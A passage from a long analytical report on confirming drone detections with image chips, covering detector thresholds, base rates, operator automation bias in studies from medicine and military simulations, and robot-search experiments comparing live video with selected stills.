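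Thresholds have the same problem. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear-day images to set a threshold at which a car's detector would miss no more than 20 per cent of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent. Lowering the threshold brought misses back under 20 per cent but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. No drone on a weak link could send that many chips, so its operators would have to accept more misses at night.

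### Objects that are not on the list

A detector that has no label for tractors may call one a truck with a high confidence score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows an example in which a detector with no category for giraffes labelled one as a horse, its nearest category, with a confidence of 0.96.

Montoya and colleagues tested three families of detectors on objects outside their lists of categories. Objects that resembled a listed category, such as a zebra when the list included horses, were the most likely to get a wrong label. Most objects that resembled no listed category got no label at all. In a war zone, the operator might therefore receive a lorry with a crane labelled as a rocket launcher, and no report of the donkey cart beside it.

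Software can flag some of these cases. Lee and colleagues compare the network's internal description of an object with its descriptions of known objects in boxes of similar size. A low score means the object is unusual for every category on the list. The giraffe scored 0.002 and a real horse 0.92. The method ranked a randomly chosen known object above a randomly chosen unknown one 91.5 to 97.5 per cent of the time, depending on the test. A drone could add this score to a report using only a few bits, but it would not help with objects the detector had missed.

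*Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the categories in military systems as "predetermined, but not exhaustive" and suggests including an "other" label. Even a correct label, such as "T-72" or "truck", does not show who is using the vehicle. In tests, when the detector finds a civilian truck of the same model as a military one, testers can count it as a correct detection, a false alarm or neither. If they count it as correct, the published accuracy will include civilian trucks among the successes.

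Words such as "identified" can be just as misleading. In an American programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe, a person on foot counted as "identified" once the software determined that they were carrying a large weapon and not timber or farm tools. An operator who didn't know this definition might think the software had recognised an enemy, when it had only classified what the person was carrying.

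### Sixteen crops from a mountainside

Venkat and Anjali, whose car-park tests traced how a drone's software dropped events, have also measured how well scores and thresholds carry over to new places. Their *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) covers drones searching for missing people. These drones weren't used to choose targets, but they had the same constraints: people appeared only a few pixels wide, the onboard computer was small, and the radio link was too narrow for video.

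The main test used aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. In the downloaded version, 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images, so a detector could have scored well by memorizing them. Removing duplicates left 1,582 images of 3,091 people at 15 locations. YOLO11n, a small off-the-shelf detector, was trained to find people at some of these locations. Images from a further location were used to set a threshold that should give 0.5 false alarms per image, and this threshold was applied unchanged at other locations the detector had not been trained on. The test was then repeated with a target of 1.0 false alarms per image.

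The detector overshot both targets by about 1.7 times, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 times in an earlier run with the same method. Venkat and Anjali's own, smaller detector overshot by 3.6 to 4.5 times, so the better detector reduced the overshoot but didn't eliminate it.

They also tested a second check on the ground. The drone would send its 16 highest-scoring crops from each image, and a separate neural network would score them again. This network was still small, with 842,000 parameters, but it had been trained specifically to distinguish the detector's correct detections from its mistakes.

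| Scores used | Recall, target 0.5 | False alarms per image | Recall, target 1.0 | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n, all detections | 45.1% | 0.87 | 53.1% | 1.68 |
| YOLO11n, top 16 only | 44.9% | 0.86 | 52.5% | 1.63 |
| Ground model, same 16 | 53.7% | 0.64 | 61.6% | 1.15 |

At the lower target, the ground model raised recall from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent using the same crops, a gain of 8.8 points (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 12.5). An identical network trained on shuffled labels found only 6.6 per cent of people, so the real one had learned something about what people look like. The crops evidently contained usable evidence that the detector's scores did not reflect. An operator should therefore be slow to dismiss a chip because its score is low.

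The fall in false alarms from 0.86 to 0.64 is much less certain. False alarms fell at only six of the 15 locations and rose at five, and the interval for the change ran from a fall of 0.75 to a rise of 0.30. Venkat and Anjali do not claim a reduction. They also chose the paired analysis after seeing the first results and have not repeated the experiment. One location accounted for about half the gain in recall.

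Even 0.64 false alarms per image would be a heavy load for an operator. At two images a second, one drone would produce about 77 false alarms a minute, though many could be repeat detections of the same rock. Software would have to combine the repeats before an operator could check them.

Sending only 16 crops also leaves out some of the people the detector found, which the table doesn't show. The detector's full set of candidates, including those with very low scores, contained 81 per cent of the people, while the top 16 contained 71 per cent. Recall is almost the same in the first two rows because most of the people left out scored below the threshold anyway. But a better model or a human on the ground might have recognised them.

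Venkat and Anjali then filmed people from a drone with a high-resolution camera pointing straight down. From 117 metres, the best YOLO11n set-up searched each frame in 24 pieces and had a walker in red among its top 16 detections in 92 per cent of samples. Searching the whole frame once, at reduced size, found the walker in under 2 per cent. The set-up that worked best at 117 metres found the same walker in only 4 per cent of samples at 9 metres, so the settings may need to change with the drone's height.

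Even the best set-up placed a still person in earth-toned clothes in the top 16 in only 0 to 7.5 per cent of samples. The person lay in the open at 117 metres, sat by a tree at 90 metres and was half under branches at 60 metres. When the person wore a bright vest, the rate was 100 per cent at 90 metres and 95 per cent at 60 metres. The clips were all of one still person at one site, and height, clothing, pose and cover changed together, so the results do not show which of these mattered most.

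This result is the most worrying in the study for target confirmation. Civilians sheltering from drones are likely to keep still, and few wear bright vests. Although the detector was searching only for people, it left this person out of nearly every set of 16 crops.

YOLO11 dates from 2024, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) describes two later generations, YOLO26 and YOLO27. The small versions of YOLO27 preserve more of the fine detail needed to find small objects, so they might do better on the still person. They would need testing in each new place before anyone relied on their thresholds.

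### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The detector finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of everything else. It reports 9 targets and 19.8 other objects (2 per cent of 990), so the share of its reports that are right is

9 ÷ (9 + 19.8) = 31 per cent.

More than two reports in three are wrong, because even a small percentage of 990 harmless objects is larger than 9. The base rate, the share of all objects that really are targets, matters as much here as the quality of the detector:

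| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 10 | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

A manufacturer could test this detector on a range where half the objects were tanks and truthfully report that 98 per cent of its detections were right. An army could then fly it over farmland, where tanks are rare, and find that most of its detections were wrong even though the software was working properly. Intelligence that enemy vehicles are in the area raises the base rate and makes each detection more believable. If the intelligence is wrong, the operator will believe the detections too readily.

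Now add an operator who checks each chip, accepting 90 per cent of the correct reports and 20 per cent of the false ones. The operator approves 8.1 real targets and 3.96 other objects:

8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 3.96) = 67 per cent.

The check prevents about 16 wrongful attacks and more than doubles the share of reports that are correct, but a third of the approvals are still wrong. For 95 per cent of approvals to be right, the operator would have to accept only about 2 per cent of the false reports while still accepting 90 per cent of the correct ones. Few people could do that with small compressed pictures of vehicles they had not seen before.

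If the false reports look so much like targets that the operator accepts half of them, the result is

8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 9.9) = 45 per cent.

The operator now approves ten wrong objects for every eight right ones.

### The chip is not a second witness

That last case is more realistic than it may seem, because the harmless objects shown to the operator are the ones the detector mistook for targets, not a random selection.

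Suppose 40 of the 990 harmless objects are farm machines that look like military vehicles from above, and 950 are ordinary cars and sheds. The detector flags 40 per cent of the machines and 0.4 per cent of the rest, which gives 16 + 3.8 = 19.8 false reports, as before. The operator would accept 60 per cent of the machines and 5 per cent of the rest. In a test on all 990 objects, the operator would accept about 7 per cent and look very reliable. Someone who assumed that the same rate applied to the detector's false reports would expect 85 per cent of approvals to be right.

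But most of the false reports are farm machines. Of the 19.8 false reports, the operator accepts about half (9.6 machines and 0.2 other objects), and only 45 per cent of approvals are right. The operator and the detector make the same mistakes because the same objects are hard for both, not because either has influenced the other.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a second check reduces errors only insofar as it fails on different cases from the first. They cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests and failed together far more often than they would have by chance. In breast screening, the tumours that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

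The operator and the detector also depend on the same camera. If haze hides the markings on an ambulance, it hides them from both. A second chip of the same vehicle, taken a moment later from the same angle, adds much less evidence than a view from another drone.

The label may also rest partly on surroundings that the chip leaves out. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) describes tests on three common detectors to find the smallest sets of pixels sufficient to produce a detection. In 62 to 75 per cent of images, at least some of those pixels lay outside the bounding box.

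The human check still has some value, because people and software sometimes fail on different pictures. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' mistakes were more like one another's than like the doctors'.

Before relying on operators to catch a detector's errors, armed forces could measure how often both make the same mistake. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record a doctor's unaided judgement, run the software on the same cases, and count how often both are wrong. For drones, testers would show operators the detector's false alarms with the labels removed and count how often they accept them as targets. Operators could accept more false alarms in use, when they see the label first and it may sway them.

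Such a test needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues give the example of an imaginary hospital where doctors are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the software in 7.5 per cent. They suggest rejecting the software if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and require enough cases to rule out a higher figure. Even if the errors were independent, a test of 1,000 cases would rule this out only 3 per cent of the time, and a test of 20,000 cases 60 per cent of the time. Military testers would struggle to collect that many cases, since they may have to rent foreign vehicles and pay for flights to photograph them.

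## How the machine's label sways the operator

An operator who opens a detection report sees the detector's label beside the image chip. In experiments, people shift their judgement towards a machine's answer even when it is wrong, and they tend to shift more when they are unsure what they saw. A small, compressed chip will often leave an operator unsure. Some of this shift is sensible, because the detector may well be right about an object the operator can't make out.

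### When agreement becomes a mistake

Suppose an operator looks at a chip and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it shows a tank. The operator then sees the label "tank, 0.9" and raises the estimate to 65 per cent. If the detector has a good record in similar conditions, it is reasonable to rely on the label in this way, much as a doctor might revise a diagnosis after a blood test.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards the first suggestion they receive. An operator who reads "tank" before studying the chip may see a gun barrel in a streak of pixels that would have looked like a shadow under the label "truck". This can happen even if the operator doesn't trust the detector, since even irrelevant numbers can pull people's estimates towards them.

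Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An operator might approve an attack on a haystack because the software labeled it "tank". The operator might also overlook a man beside a truck because the software drew no box around him.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

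The operator above moved from 40 to 65 when the advice was 90, which gives a weight of 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 does not prove bias, because averaging is a good way to combine two independent and equally accurate estimates. Researchers also need to know whether the advice was right. For yes-or-no answers, they can count how often people give up a correct answer after wrong advice.

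*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used both measures with 28 pathology specialists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In their new estimates, they gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the machine's. A ten-second countdown on half the images raised the weight they gave the machine's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48.

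The AI system brought the specialists' estimates closer to the truth on average, but its wrong advice overturned 38 correct answers, while its right advice corrected 29 wrong ones. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25 per cent threshold for DNA testing. The 38 cases are 7 per cent of all 560 assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI system was right or the specialist was already wrong, so the percentage understates the risk of wrong advice overturning a correct answer. The countdown did not make this happen more often, but it increased the average size of the resulting errors from 19 to 28 percentage points.

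### Why a blurred chip gives the label more pull

Suppose a detector has to tell tanks from trucks, which are equally common, and is right 75 per cent of the time. With a sharp chip, the operator alone would be right 95 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, the chance that the label is right is

0.75 × 0.05 ÷ (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 14 per cent,

so the operator should reject it. With a blurred chip, the operator alone would be right only 60 per cent of the time, and the result is

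0.75 × 0.40 ÷ (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 67 per cent.

When a chip is blurred, the operator doesn't have enough evidence to overrule the label, so accepting it is reasonable. Even an operator who reasons well would therefore accept every label on a blurred chip, and the human check would catch none of the detector's errors on those chips.

Radiologists also change their minds more often when the visible evidence is weak. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), two radiologists read each of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Six weeks later, they read them again with an AI system's scores and markings. Among mammograms initially rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, the first reader changed from suspicious to clear in 30 per cent of cases and the second in 48 per cent. Among those rated 5,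 the first reader changed one and the second none. Both readers reversed about a quarter of the cases with one visible sign of cancer, but only 6 and 2 per cent of those with three or more.

Some of these changes might have happened on any second reading. But ordinary inconsistency should produce changes in both directions, and only 6 of the 174 went from clear to suspicious.

Most of the changes were correct. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also report that wrong advice did more damage when the signs were subtle, but their figures don't clearly support this. One reader wrongly reversed their decision in 6 of 100 cases with distorted tissue, a subtle sign, and in 5 of 100 with calcium deposits, a more obvious one. It is safer to conclude that weak evidence makes people more willing to change their minds, whether the advice is good or bad.

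With the AI system's help, the radiologists recalled far fewer healthy women, but the share of cancers they found fell from 81 to 75 per cent. They found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found. In effect, they dismissed things they had once noticed because the system hadn't marked them. A drone operator could likewise dismiss a faint shape beside a truck if the detector had labelled only the truck.

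### A robot that disagreed at random

The best-known experiment on machine advice about killing used worthless advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

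A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected onto a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong.

Participants kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time when the robot agreed, but reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when it disagreed. In the rounds where it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, barely better than chance. The loss across all rounds was about half as large, because the robot's agreement changed almost nothing. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference.

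Participants still used some judgement when the robot disagreed with them. They gave up an estimated 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. This estimate, from the published figures, assumes that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. They were also less willing to reverse their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies.

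Participants who switched their answer when the robot disagreed had been less confident to begin with, averaging 49 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. After switching, their confidence was still only 48, so they decided whether to fire based on an answer they doubted. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the robot agreed or disagreed at random. An operator might similarly become much surer of their reading of a poor chip just because the label matches their first guess.

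The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared the humanlike robot with a talking machine that did not look human and one that only displayed its answers as text. When the machine disagreed with them, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications with the humanlike robot, 68.9 per cent with the other talking machine and 65.1 per cent with the text display. A drone's label is also only text, and this result suggests that text has nearly as much influence as a talking robot.

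Accuracy in the rounds where the person and the machine disagreed fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Accuracy can fall this low because a machine that contradicts people who are usually right will usually be wrong. The same calculation as before, applied to this experiment's averages, implies that people gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, but the paper's statistical model indicates the opposite.

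These percentages do not predict how often drone operators would follow a wrong label. The task tested memory of flashed pictures, and the picture that reappeared contained no clue to the answer. An operator can look at a chip again, although a badly blurred one may not help much more. The participants were university students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model military identification.

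Nobody told the participants whether their answers or the machine's were correct. In the second experiment, they rated the machine's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so switching to its answers made sense given those beliefs. Their mistake was believing in the machine's ability without evidence, and an operator could make the same mistake with a new detector.

### Cadets and civilians

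Future army officers followed wrong advice less often than civilians in a task closer to target confirmation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age from nine countries who had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail, some of which were partly or fully hidden.

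After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested ("high confidence") and others as still in testing ("low confidence"). These labels referred to the adviser's testing record, not to a score for each picture. An operator who reads "tank, 0.9" has a score for one object and may know nothing about how well the detector has been tested.

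The cadets switched their answers a little over half as often as the civilians, but the paper gives two sets of rates without explaining why they differ. Its summary tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while its comparison of conditions gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The paper defines switching as giving a final answer that differs from the first. Since the advice was random, it should have contradicted people about half the time. At the higher rates, cadets would have reversed roughly 28 per cent of their answers after the advice contradicted them and civilians 46 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment.

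Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The civilians switched almost equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Both groups treated the algorithm and the human analyst much the same.

The researchers studied accuracy in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

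The cadets may have done better because they were better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds without time pressure, they were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. A difference remained in the comparison adjusted for practice scores, but that comparison can't show whether it came from military training, lessons about AI or the kind of person who goes to West Point. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

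Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure almost certainly includes people who had already given the right answer. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the experiment should have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The paper's total is 1,592, so it seems to include all of these trials, not just those where the AI disagreed with the participant. Someone who answered "friendly", was told "friendly" and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often people reject correct AI advice.

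### What a score on each image does

Medical imaging offers closer evidence on scores for individual pictures. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI system gave a percentage for each abnormality, with a red triangle if it was 60 or more. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, and the other eight had to record their own answers first.

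The triangle had a large effect on which abnormalities radiologists reported, even when the scores were nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the AI results from the start reported 20 per cent of the abnormalities that scored 55 to 59 and 48 per cent of those that scored 60 to 65. The figures were 25 and 40 per cent for radiologists who answered before seeing the AI results. This second group changed few answers after seeing them, so most of its 15-point increase must have come from differences between the X-rays. Subtracting that increase from the first group's 28-point increase leaves about 13 percentage points, which is a fair estimate of the triangle's effect.

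A drone's reporting threshold could have a similar effect. A vehicle that scores 0.61 may reach the operator labeled "tank", while one that scores 0.59 arrives as "unknown" or not at all, even though their scores are nearly the same.

Seeing the AI results first influenced radiologists most on abnormalities they often disagree about. When the system flagged one of these, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who answered first. Seeing the results first made almost no difference for clearer abnormalities, and little for life-threatening conditions, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those conditions. Operators might likewise be more careful when lives are at stake, though Holbrook and colleagues' participants still deferred to the machine after a reminder about dead children.

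Other studies have found much larger drops in accuracy when the machine is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage. The table shows how often participants chose the right rating in the first study and the right next step for the patient in the second.

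| Readers | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

These drops include both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of right advice, which raises accuracy in the other column. In tests of real AI systems, part of the difference may also arise because the machine fails on pictures that people find hard anyway. That could explain part of the result in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography study in which accuracy was 78 per cent with correct suggestions and 28 per cent with incorrect ones. It is a weaker explanation for Dratsch and colleagues' results, because the researchers made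 up the suggestions.

The advanced trainees' stability is encouraging, but they had a full written description of each scan to compare with the AI system's percentage. The wrong percentages were also typically off by about 41 points. An operator with a poor image chip has much less to compare the score with, and a wrong score of 0.8 may look plausible.

Some evidence suggests that a low score makes people more careful. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 clinicians reviewed breast ultrasound images. They trusted and agreed with the AI system slightly less when its score was below 90 per cent, and took longer to decide. The paper also links high scores to worse accuracy, but its statistics for that result look inconsistent because it reports a tiny effect as significant and one almost six times larger as not significant.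 All the clinicians also went through the test conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Ignoring the machine can also kill civilians. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. They take this account from an earlier policy paper, not from the official inquiry.

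People can underuse good advice even when they see how good it is. For *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), Love, Gronau and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving pattern. Participants then saw a computer's estimate, answered again, and were shown the true proportion. At first, the computer's average error was only 0.75 percentage points, compared with 3.06 for the participants. They gave its advice a weight of 0.57, where 1 would mean copying it. This cut their error to 1.58 points, but copying the computer would have cut it to 0.75.

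When the researchers made the computer's advice much worse, the weight fell to 0.32. It rose only to 0.46 when the advice became accurate again, and participants' final answers were less accurate than in the first phase. If a detector performs badly for a week, operators could similarly trust it less for some time after its developers fix it.

Most participants moved a fairly constant share of the way towards the computer's answer, however far it was from their own. Few became more suspicious when the gap was large. If operators behaved the same way, an absurdly wrong score would move them further than a slightly wrong one. The first bad estimate came after a long run of good ones, and participants still gave it a weight of 0.50 before they saw the true answer. The weight fell more sharply only after they had seen the errors. Drone operators may not find out what they hit for weeks, if ever.

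### Changing what the operator sees

One remedy is to hide the label until the operator has recorded a judgement. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI results changed 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards. That was about 5 per cent of the answers that had disagreed with the system. On the abnormalities with the most reliable answers, these radiologists were right 66 per cent of the time when the system was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw the AI results from the start. When the system was right, they were slightly less accurate, at 94 per cent compared with 96, and there was little difference overall. Answering first did not take noticeably longer.

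Answering first protected people much less in the experiments on robots and aircraft. Participants in both had to record a judgement before receiving any advice, and many still switched. The machine's answer can't have shaped that first judgement, which rules out the simplest form of anchoring. The radiologists were experts who could return to a detailed X-ray, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a faint memory. An operator with a sharp chip of a tank is probably more like the radiologists, and one with a blurred chip more like Holbrook's participants.

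A recorded first answer is useful even if the operator later changes it. In the earlier example, where the detector was right 75 per cent of the time and the operator 60 per cent, suppose the rules allowed approval only if both had reached the same answer separately. They would agree in 55 per cent of cases, and the shared answer would be right in

0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 82 per cent of them.

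Combining the operator's judgement with the detector's gives a better result than either alone, though still far from good enough for an attack. The result will be worse when targets are rare or when the same objects are difficult for both. The gain disappears if the operator sees the label first and simply agrees with it. A commander reviewing the strike later would find two matching answers in the record and could easily mistake them for two separate judgements.

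Even with the label hidden, an operator knows that the drone only sends chips of suspected targets. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists flagged many more healthy women when half the mammograms showed cancer, even without AI. They correctly cleared 67 per cent of healthy women, compared with 98 per cent in the original screening, although the original radiologists also had access to medical histories. Mixing in archived chips of harmless objects might keep operators more alert to false alarms. The ground station could store these chips, so they would not use the drone's radio link.

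Removing the score prevents operators from reading 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance, but the label then looks equally certain at 0.61 and 0.99. The red triangle in the X-ray study shows how much a yes-or-no mark can influence people, even with the percentage beside it. Broad bands such as "weak match" and "strong match" would avoid false precision, but nearly equal scores could fall into different bands. A better display might show how often labels with similar scores had been correct in recent tests under similar conditions. The cadets did respond to information about an adviser's testing, although the civilians did not.

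Operators who can't identify the object in a chip also need to be able to answer "cannot tell", rather than having to trust or reject the label. Neither of the main experiments allowed this answer. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to choose between enemy and civilian even when they were about 49 per cent confident, and Kahn and colleagues completely hid one of the three identifying features in some of the harder rounds. Some of the switching may just show what people do when they have to guess.

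Operators may not use a "cannot tell" option even if they have one. The veterinary radiologists could ask for a colleague's opinion but did so for only about 1 per cent of findings. Those who had answered first were less likely to ask when they disagreed with the AI system. A military operator might worry that "cannot tell" would look indecisive, so the rules would have to treat it as a normal answer that blocks approval until better evidence arrives.

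Training probably helps, but most of the evidence comes from comparing people who already differed in experience. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the machine, but the effect was small.

Love and colleagues' results suggest that operators should practise on chips with known answers and find out after each one whether they and the detector were right. The exercises would need to resemble mission conditions and include wrong labels that look convincing, along with enough correct labels to stop operators from learning to reject everything.

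## Experiments comparing live video with selected stills

Hiding the label or training the operator can reduce the machine's influence, but neither supplies the information live video would have shown. Researchers can test how much that information matters by giving people the same task with live video and with stills. In the fullest series of such experiments, from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, people used robots to search simulated disaster sites for injured victims. Those who saw stills usually found about as many victims as those who watched video, and in some experiments they made fewer mistakes.

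Lewis, Wang and colleagues explain in *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks* that the series began with RoboCup Rescue, a competition for rescue robots that had restricted radio capacity to make its simulations more realistic. The team built a display of stills to cope with the restriction, and it worked so well that they tested it against live video with no limit on radio capacity.

The table gives the average number of targets each participant found in the five experiments that Lewis, Wang and colleagues review. In the first four, a victim counted as found if the participant marked a spot on a map within two metres of the victim's location. In the last, which used drones, the limit was 100 metres.

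| Experiment | People | Robots | Found with video | Found with stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panorama study | 21 | 4 | about 5 | about 4 |
| Second panorama study | 29 | 4 | 4.80 | 5.36 |
| | | 8 | 7.07 | 5.50 |
| | | 12 | 4.73 | 4.71 |
| First image-queue study | 32 | 12 | 9.10 | 8.51 |
| Second image-queue study | 30 | 12 | 9.03 | 8.73 |
| SUAVE | 12 | 11 drones | 5.50 | 5.67 |

### Panoramas instead of video

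In the panorama studies, operators sent ground robots through a simulated building by setting points on a map. At the end of each route, the robot stopped and turned its camera to record a panorama. An icon on the map showed where the robot had taken it, and the operator could open it at any time. In the video condition, operators watched live video from all the robots at once.

*Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Video in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Wang and colleagues, 2008) reported that people searching with four robots found about one more victim with live video than with still panoramas, a small but statistically significant difference. People using video found more victims if they switched often between robots, while switching made no difference with panoramas. This suggested that people using video were missing victims who appeared in views they weren't watching. If so, stills should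 do better compared with video as the number of robots grew.

*Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots and found that people using live video and people using static panoramas were equally successful. The only large gap was at eight robots, where video did better. Lewis, Wang and colleagues later called video's overall lead significant, but by their test statistic, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. The video group also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not assigned people to the two displays at random.

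*Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, by Lewis and Sycara, reports that people using video placed victims more accurately on the map in both studies. The 2009 paper reports the same result, but the later review reports no difference in accuracy. Lewis and Sycara take the poorer placement as a sign that people using panoramas had a weaker sense of where things were. They also offer the simpler explanation that people using video could drive a robot closer to a victim, which made the distance easier to judge.

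The drone's detection report gives the object's position, so the operator doesn't have to mark it on a map. But the operator may still need to judge how far a person is from the target, and can't move the camera closer to check.

### How the image queue chose pictures

Panoramas left out everything the robots passed between stops. The next display, the image queue, showed pictures that software chose from everything the robots had filmed. *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, by Wang, Kolling and colleagues, reported the first test. In it, the robots also navigated on their own, whichever display the operator used.

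The software stored every frame with the robot's position and a laser scan of its surroundings. From these it worked out which part of the floor was visible in each frame. It then ranked the frames by how much new floor they showed:

value = floor area visible in the frame − the part already visible in frames the operator has viewed

Suppose the best frame shows 60 square metres of a room. A frame taken a second later shows 55 of the same 60, so its value falls to zero once the operator has viewed the first. A frame from another doorway shows 40 square metres, 15 of which the first frame already covers, so its value is 25 and it comes next.

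Selecting the best frames removes much of the repetition. After 15 minutes of exploration, the ten best frames showed 70 per cent of the area the robots had covered, and the best hundred showed 90 per cent. At 30 frames a second, twelve robots would have recorded 324,000 frames in that time.

Wang, Kolling and colleagues recruited 32 people who had never controlled robots. Each searched for 15 minutes with live video and 15 minutes with the queue, in a simulated office building of about 5,000 square metres with 100 victims. Nobody had time to finish, and on average they explored a fifth of the building.

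The small difference in victims found could easily have been due to chance. But the number of victims who appeared on a robot's camera and were not marked by the operator fell from 9.34 with video to 7.48 with the queue, and false marks fell from 2.4 to 1. Operators also reported a lower workload with the queue, particularly less time pressure and effort.

The drop in missed victims somewhat overstates the benefit of the queue, because the robots also filmed fewer victims with the queue. They filmed about 18.4 victims (those found plus those missed) with video and 16.0 with the queue. People found 49 per cent of the filmed victims with video and 53 per cent with the queue. At 49 per cent, people using the queue would have missed 8.1 victims, so about two thirds of the drop probably came from the robots filming fewer. People using video may have steered robots towards victims, since they took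 manual control of a robot 21 times per session, compared with 5 times with the queue.

The reduction in false marks is more relevant to target confirmation. About 21 per cent of marks were false with video and 11 per cent with the queue. Most of the false marks were well outside the two-metre limit, so they were not victims marked slightly out of position.

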